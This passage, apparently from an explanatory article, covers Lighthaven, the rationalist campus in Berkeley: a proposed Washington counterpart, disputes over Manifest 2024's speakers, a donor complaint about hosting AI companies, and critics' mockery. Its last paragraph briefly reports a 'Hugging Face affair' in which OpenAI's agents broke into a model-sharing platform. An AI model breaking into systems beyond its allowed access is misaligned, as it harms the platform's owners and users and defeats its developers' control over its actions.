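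*Lighthaven DC* includes a story about how this would work. A congressional staffer comes in for a meeting about AI, hears about a conference that weekend and stays for dinner. When the attendees hum together to quiet the room, the staffer half expects someone to bring out robes. By the end of the evening, the staffer has learned the rationalist technique of restating a disagreement without the word causing trouble, and has an invitation to a weekly reading group. The imagined venue recruits the staffer much as the real one recruited Aaronson, though he had already known the community for years.

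The monastery comparison is mostly about how Lighthaven runs. Monasteries sell beer or eggs to support their religious work, and Lighthaven sells conference space to support scholarship. Its "abbot", evidently Habryka, holds an awkward mixture of practical, cultural and political authority. The author notes that the comparison fails in one respect, because the conferences are also part of Lighthaven's mission, while beer only brings in money.

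When a similar venue was proposed for Washington under the name "Lighthaven East", a commenter who had apparently helped to rebuild the original objected that its willingness to be weird was essential. The commenter argued that original thoughts tend to fall outside what is respectable, so it is hard to design a place for producing them while also keeping on good terms with people in power. A Washington venue could copy many of Lighthaven's surface features and still be a fundamentally different product, so the commenter suggested thinking of it as "building the Anti-Lighthaven". A decent event centre would be fine too, the commenter added, but calling it "Lighthaven East" would mislead people.

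The author had spent a week trying to write a more neutral version, but it didn't move him. He replied that Washington is more open to strange ideas than rationalists suppose. Policymakers will happily share unorthodox views with someone they have just met, but they are put off by visitors who don't understand their constraints. Senators had recently introduced prominent advocates of AI safety at public events. He wanted the venue to be weird "in a well-calibrated way", with robes only at parties.

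This is a good answer to the worry that Washington would reject a weird venue, but it is less convincing on whether the venue would stay weird. He turned down suggestions of a cheaper rural site because the point was to influence policy, and a director who needs senators to keep coming has a reason to make the venue less weird.

Readers did persuade him to change the name from "Lighthaven East" to "Lighthaven DC", partly to make the purpose clearer and partly to leave room for another eastern version less concerned with policy. The new name is still a working title, since he thinks it is "exceedingly difficult to beat Lighthaven at being a Lighthaven". He suggested "Posterity Center", and readers suggested "Schelling Hall" and "Spero". Someone in the discussion warned that people would just say "Lighthaven DC" if the official name was hard to spell.

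Commenters readily took up the usage. One asked whether Philadelphia had a Lighthaven-shaped hole, and a New Yorker guessed that most big cities did. Another worried about a venue getting stuck in Washington's bubble "like Lighthaven often is" in San Francisco's. In that last comment, the name refers to the people, much as "the White House" can mean an administration.

### Why a building?

The rationalist movement grew up on blogs but came to be known by the name of a former hotel, partly because people keep going back there. The Sequences reading group reached its 68th meeting on 3 February 2026, according to Garrett's *Lighthaven Sequences Reading Group #68 (Tuesday 2/3)*. If the numbering is right, the group had met in about nine weeks out of ten since it began.

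The meetings are also easy to join. The address that moderators removed in 2023 now appears on public invitations. In the June 2026 Astral Codex Ten post *Berkeley Meetup This Wednesday*, Alexander told readers they could come without paying, registering or knowing anything about the blog. He also said the Berkeley meetup was usually the biggest in its round of meetups. In New York, by contrast, the usual meeting place is a private apartment that holds 25 or 30 people.

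Constellation, also in Berkeley, has regular visitors too, and hosts much of the Bay Area's AI-safety work, as Alexander noted in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 406*. Its name has spread a little (the Washington author mentions a possible "Constellation East"), but there is little sign that people use it for a whole movement. That is probably because Constellation is mainly an office, while Lighthaven belongs to the organisation that runs LessWrong. People who live nowhere near Berkeley read about Lighthaven on the forum they already use. Lightcone also lends the campus to Alexander's meetups, as he mentioned when he asked readers to donate in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 413*, so his blog, the movement's other main gathering place online, sends people there too.

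### How far the name has travelled

Outside the community, mostly reporters and critics use the name, and they usually have to explain it. Two technology publications covered a conference on AI consciousness at Lighthaven in November 2025. Transformer's *The very hard problem of AI consciousness* described the venue as "a rationalist-owned Berkeley campus", and Platformer's *Inside the debate over AI consciousness* described its atmosphere as "somewhere between a WeWork and the Shire". If readers of specialist AI newsletters need the name explained, the general public has probably not heard of the place.

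Critics tend to use Lighthaven as a symbol. Kleske's critical primer *Rationalists* (2026) lists it with the movement's texts and rituals under the heading "A Church of Reason". Kleske also wrongly writes that about $3 million in crowdfunding paid for the purchase; the money came from Tallinn's loan.

The artist Cassie Thornton went to an evening event at Lighthaven for people afraid that AI would kill them. In *Public hands*, Thornton (2026) described "the people inside" as all working together to protect the public from AI. Thornton based this description on one event's panel and audience, although outside organisations run most of what happens on the campus.

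## Why have its guests and hosts been criticised and mocked?

Most criticism of Lighthaven is about who goes there. In June 2024 the Guardian objected to speakers at Manifest, the prediction-market conference. In November 2025 a member of Lighthaven's writing residency objected to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Other writers have mocked the place.

### The speakers at Manifest 2024

The Guardian's report, by Jason Wilson and Ali Winston, appeared about a week after the conference. According to the published replies, it argued that events at Lighthaven had given a platform to people linked to eugenics and scientific racism (claims of racial superiority or inferiority presented as science). It also covered the FTX lawsuit.

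Some of the best support for the charge came from an anonymous attendee of LessOnline, Summer Camp and Manifest who thought the Guardian article was flawed. They wrote on the EA Forum that they had mostly had a great time and that the Guardian had often been unfair to effective altruists, but they agreed with most of its description of Manifest. They counted eight special guests at LessOnline and Manifest whom they associated with eugenics or "human biodiversity", a label for the study of inherited racial differences that critics consider a euphemism for scientific racism.

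The attendee said these guests had attracted others with the same interests, who played a "tiring game" of testing how strangers would react to talk about race. One way they began was by professing an interest in "demographics". Many of them also went to an after-party at the home of Curtis Yarvin, whom the attendee called anti-democratic. Yarvin did not attend the conference.

Anyone could buy a ticket to Manifest, so the organisers had limited control over the crowd, but they chose the speakers. Austin Chen (2024), in *Why so many racists at Manifest*, published the full list of 57. If all eight were on it, they made up about one in seven, but some may have been guests only of LessOnline. One critic doubted that shared interests could explain so many, pointing out that actuaries, statisticians and safety engineers also have some connection to forecasting and that Manifest had made little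 use of them.

Critics also worried that the problem would reinforce itself. People whom other conferences turn away are especially likely to accept an invitation, their presence attracts more like them, and everyone else starts to stay away. Scott Alexander once wrote that a community founded to oppose witch-hunts would end up with "approximately three principled civil libertarians and seven zillion witches".

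Some evidence suggests that people did stay away. A professional forecaster who runs an AI think tank, the sort of person Manifest would want, told Chen that he doesn't attend because of guests with "edgy" opinions. Another forecaster, who had spent a couple of years in the top 25 on Metaculus, said they would never go to a conference where a "scientific racist" gave a talk. One of Manifest's own volunteers said they wouldn't have come if they had known what people would be discussing. These are only three people, and nobody seems to have surveyed those who stayed away.

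A black attendee of Manifest almost stayed away because of Richard Hanania, a right-leaning writer who has apologised for his involvement in white nationalism more than a decade ago. The attendee found many of the "edgy" people very friendly and felt fine afterwards, but thought plenty of reasonable people would not. They asked the event's defenders not to mistake that reaction for a lack of intellectual curiosity.

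Several others said they had heard hardly any racist remarks. Both accounts could be true, since the three events had more than 200 sessions and people who sound out strangers don't approach everyone. The anonymous attendee gave few examples because they feared the details would identify them, so it is hard to judge how extreme the talk was. Respondents to Manifest's feedback form gave an average score of 9.0 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. Saul Munn, another organiser, acknowledged that the people most bothered by racism would probably have stayed away or left early.

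### What the organisers said

Chen had invited about 40 of the roughly 60 special guests, and asked people to be angry with him rather than with his colleagues or Lighthaven. He had looked for notable people who had something interesting to say and whom attendees would enjoy hearing. He found some of Hanania's tweets "quite distasteful" and wouldn't have invited him based on those, but he thought better of Hanania's essays. He also argued that a prediction market needs people who disagree enough to bet against each other, so it will naturally attract disagreeable people.

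The best example of what this openness can achieve is a debate between Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, and Brian Chau, who wants to speed it up and was one of the guests the Guardian criticised. Elmore wrote that she would never have debated Chau on a podcast, because she didn't want to promote his organisation. But at Manifest she found that people sympathetic to his views would listen to hers. Rachel Weinberg, the third organiser, disliked much of Chau's writing but heard from a friend in AI safety that the debate had been very informative. She also recalled Hanania saying after the 2023 conference that talking to trans women there had opened his mind.

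These are good reasons to invite opponents to argue with each other, but weaker reasons to honour a guest whose most offensive views nobody is there to challenge. Several forum commenters therefore wanted to keep ticket sales open but take more care in choosing special guests, who get free entry and a place on the website.

Manifest's organisers partly agreed with the criticism. A couple of months before the event, they had worried that they had invited too many controversial people, so Chen looked for guests who were "warm, kind and gracious". Afterwards, Weinberg called the concentration of edgy people "weirdly high", and Munn guessed that the event had been about 5% too edgy. A commenter calculated that reducing the share of "scientific racists" from eight guests in sixty by five percentage points would still leave five.

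### Mistakes on both sides

Quillette's *In Defence of Manifest 2024* (2024), written by an attendee, lists the article's errors. The reporters had called Manifund a prediction market, when it gives out grants. They had also named the wrong parent organisation and registered agent for the company that held the campus. They wrote that Habryka had not answered a request for comment, which he says never reached him. The attendee complained that the corrections took nearly two days.

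The Guardian corrected the description of Manifund and the two company details, according to an amendment notice quoted in a SneerClub thread started by David Gerard (2024), one of the forum's moderators. The newspaper also added Habryka's comment on the disputed claim about FTX's money, along with details of the refunded deposit. None of the listed corrections concerned the speakers' views.

Quillette also complained that the reporters relied on guilt by association. They had grouped rationalists with the investor Marc Andreessen, for instance, although he backs the rapid AI development that most rationalists fear. They had also called the philosopher Jonathan Anomaly a eugenicist. Anomaly has published a defence of "eugenics", but he uses the word for voluntary choices such as screening embryos, while many readers will think of forced sterilisation or the Nazis.

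This objection is fair. Even a forum critic who wanted far-right speakers kept out thought it would be hard to exclude "eugenicists", because some academic philosophers defend voluntary eugenics. The critic thought it would be much easier to exclude people who had written for white-nationalist websites and shown too little regret for it.

Quillette's defence of the genetics writer Razib Khan is less convincing. It objected that the reporters had attacked him "not for anything he has written or said", but for publishing in a right-wing magazine and once writing a letter to VDare, a white-nationalist site. But Khan did write the letter, so readers could reasonably want to know what was in it.

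The professional forecaster who criticised Manifest first claimed that Hanania thought using they/them pronouns was worse than genocide. In the essay, Hanania had called it "deranged" that pronouns motivated him so much, and the forecaster apologised for misreading it. He still objected to Hanania, partly because Hanania had written a tweet calling "these people" animals, a phrase many took to mean black people. Hanania told another commenter that he had meant criminals and those who excuse them, and admitted, "I know how it looks." Critics wondered why, if he knew that, he hadn't deleted the tweet.

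TracingWoodgrains, a pseudonymous writer and Manifest speaker, defended Hanania as someone who challenges his mostly right-wing readers, for example on factory farming. He hoped the forecaster would come too, but said candidly that if the forecaster would attend only without Hanania, he preferred to have Hanania. Manifest's guest list affects who comes, whether or not it bans anyone.

### SneerClub and the "minor nitpicks"

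SneerClub found the requests for corrections funny. Gerard began his thread with "WE DEMAND A CORRECTION TO uh various minor nitpicks". One poster thought the rationalists had made things easy for the Guardian, because it could fix small details and leave the charge about racists standing. There was apparently a prediction market on whether the paper would issue a correction. Another poster enjoyed watching people rush to buy after the correction appeared but before the market's creator noticed.

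The point about details was shrewd, because the errors about ownership and money deserved correction but had little to do with the choice of speakers. A reader on the EA Forum also complained that the Twitter discussion was almost entirely about the mistakes.

TracingWoodgrains objected to people calling Manifest "controversial" because he thought the controversy came from a hostile article by reporters who had read a guest list and never attended. In a thread mocking him, a SneerClub poster replied that Bill Cosby would be very uncontroversial too if it weren't for one comedian's joke, meaning that bad publicity can expose a problem without creating it. Some of the controversy predated the article, since people in the community had argued in 2023 about whether to invite Hanania.

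TracingWoodgrains also wrote that Gerard had "provided background" for the Guardian's report. He gave no source for this, and Gerard didn't mention it in his thread. If true, it may help explain the article's tone, but biased sources often talk to reporters, and what they say can still be accurate.

He complained more broadly that critics like Gerard "openly despise" rationalists and would impose norms that rationalists could never accept. He has also written a long, critical account of Gerard's Wikipedia editing. A SneerClub poster looked for this lurid past and claimed to have found only people "grumpy that they couldn't turn wikipedia articles into cryptocurrency ads".

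A tamer speaker list probably wouldn't win SneerClub over, but many of the people who objected to the list were not hostile. The anonymous attendee said they would probably go again, and the organisers themselves thought they had got the balance somewhat wrong.

### Is Lightcone only the landlord?

Lightcone didn't choose Manifest's speakers. Habryka wrote that Lighthaven would rent to almost anyone who paid enough, and that it had made money on Manifest even after counting staff time. When arranging the booking, Manifest's organisers had repeatedly stressed that limits on who could attend would be very costly to them. The anonymous attendee did not think the people running Lighthaven had done anything wrong.

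Lightcone doesn't treat all its customers alike, since it gives some of them discounts. In the comments on *The Lighthaven campus is open for bookings*, a staff member was happy to trade with anyone "regardless of worldview", but said that shared views mostly affected which events Lightcone would subsidise. So a discount is a kind of endorsement, although it's hard to infer Lightcone's opinion of a customer from a full-price booking. Manifest was a profitable booking, but Habryka also called it great overall and said he would subsidise it, though he didn't approve of everyone there.

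Lightcone can't defend LessOnline by saying it only rents out the venue, because it runs the event and picks the guests. Habryka said he didn't think anyone Lightcone had invited to LessOnline remotely fitted the description of a racist. He said he would have removed a blog's author from LessOnline's list of favourite blogs if the blog had contained actual racism, whereas Manifest invited popular people with less regard for why they were popular. Gerard scoffed that a "long list of race scientists" apparently didn't count as actual racism, which blurred Habryka's distinction between the two events.

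The anonymous attendee's count is inconclusive because it combines guests of both festivals. People did discuss HBD at LessOnline, and one commenter reported starting some of those conversations. But an attendee's choice of topic is weak evidence about the invitations.

The public could easily confuse the two events. LessOnline advertised Manifest on its homepage and offered a discount to people who went to both, as a SneerClub poster pointed out. A forum reader who had followed the events only online had assumed the LessWrong team was deeply involved in Manifest, and Habryka accepted that the mistake was understandable. Lightcone isn't responsible for every speaker at a customer's conference, but if it promotes that conference alongside its own festival, it can expect to share some of the conference's reputation.

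### Sam Altman comes to Lighthaven

People worried about AI have made a different complaint about Lightcone's openness. In *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, Mikhail Samin (2025) objected that Lighthaven had hosted an event with Altman as a speaker. When he asked about it, Habryka told him that AI companies could even use the campus to recruit people to make AI more capable, perhaps at a higher price. Samin wrote this as his first post at the first Inkhaven residency, which Lightcone hosted.

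Samin didn't object to ordinary businesses serving everyone, but many of Lighthaven's donors explicitly didn't want AI companies to benefit from it, and its website promised events that would "improve humanity's long-term trajectory". Some of his friends regretted their donations. He somewhat regretted his own, which he had given as a thank-you, because he wouldn't donate to a Marriott that was equally willing to host effective altruists and AI companies. In a later version, *Sharing information about Lightcone Infrastructure*, he asked whether Lightcone was a nonprofit for helping humanity or a commercial venue that didn't discriminate "on the basis of trying to kill everyone".

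Habryka replied under Samin's post that the claim about recruiting was technically true, but that everything depended on the size of the surcharge. He said he might charge three or four times the usual cost of such an event, or more, which could cover much of Lightcone's operating costs for many months. He argued that at a high enough price the AI company would almost certainly lose more than it gained, so even people opposed to supporting AI companies should welcome the deal.

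The problem with this argument is that a company wouldn't book if it expected to lose from the deal. The argument would be stronger if it compared what each side does with its gains. If an event costs $50,000 to host and the company pays $200,000, Lightcone has $150,000 for its other work. The question is whether that money does more good than the company's recruiting does harm. Someone who thinks AI could kill everyone might reasonably conclude that it doesn't, if the event brings a leading company even a few excellent researchers.

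Habryka had described this policy over a year before Samin's post. In June 2024, while defending the rental to Manifest in the comments on a link to a Guardian article, he wrote that Lightcone might well host retreats for teams building more capable AI, although there was "basically no group of people" whose actions he condemned more. This makes the landlord defence more credible, because he was applying it to people he disapproved of far more than Manifest's guests. Donors could have learned of the policy then, but only by reading those comments.

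Much of the post concerned a separate quarrel. Samin had told Habryka about another organisation's plans and then asked him to use the information only to coordinate with that organisation. Habryka refused to agree to this retroactively, though he said he had treated the information as sensitive. He thought the post was partly retaliation. Within about a day, the post had a score of −60 on LessWrong. It also had a negative score on the EA Forum, where readers complained that the story was too vague to judge.

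### A "cult compound" with good pizza

The Nerd Reich called Lighthaven a "cult compound" in 2025, in its report on the New York Times article. Its writer had stayed there a few times when it was a cheap hotel, and found it weird that a "techno-religion" now owned it. He compared the rationalists to Jim Jones's People's Temple and the Manson Family, who "also favored eschatology and real estate". Rationalists do own some real estate and have eschatological beliefs, meaning beliefs about the end of the world.

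But people remember Jones and Manson for mass death and murder, and the writer gave no example of anyone at Lighthaven controlling or harming guests. "Compound" also suggests a closed place, whereas Lighthaven rents rooms to the public and holds free meetups. When the Guardian described Lighthaven in similar terms in 2024, someone whose team had worked on the campus replied that it was "a Hansel and Gretel looking old inn with a fence around it".

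The Nerd Reich also suggested that young tech workers join such movements because saving the universe is more exciting than a tech job. This may well be true of some of them, but it doesn't show whether AI is dangerous. The labels have since become cruder. *AI Safety Is Mostly A Sex Cult In Berkeley, California* (Gyges, 2026) argued that these people shouldn't make policy.

Thornton's September 2026 dispatch in the Oakland Review of Books is funnier and includes some first-hand observation. At the evening event on the dangers of AI, Thornton saw artificial grass, an espresso machine of a make that can cost $16,000, and gluten-free pizza that scored seven on a scale that "only goes to 8.5". About seventy people were there, but the moderator told them there were 500. Posters advertised a march from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's and then to City Hall to ask for a pause in AI development.

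The running joke is that everyone has soft hands, by which Thornton implies that the guests do no manual work and live off the technology they claim to fear. Some probably do work in AI, but soft hands aren't evidence of that, and the posters suggest that at least some people there wanted the companies to stop.

The moderator asked anyone sceptical of the danger to raise a hand. Thornton's friend did, and Thornton joined in to avoid standing out. A panellist then led the sceptics to a wood-panelled room. Thornton presents this as a way to stop them from complicating the plot, but the organisers may have wanted to give them their own discussion, since they sent a panellist along.

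Thornton's most serious criticism is that the panellists sounded like parents secretly amused by a naughty child when they discussed the Hugging Face affair, in which OpenAI's agents had broken into a platform for sharing AI models. Thornton wondered what would happen if people stopped personifying AI. It is a good question, because personifying the agents makes it easy to forget that a company built them and decided to run them.
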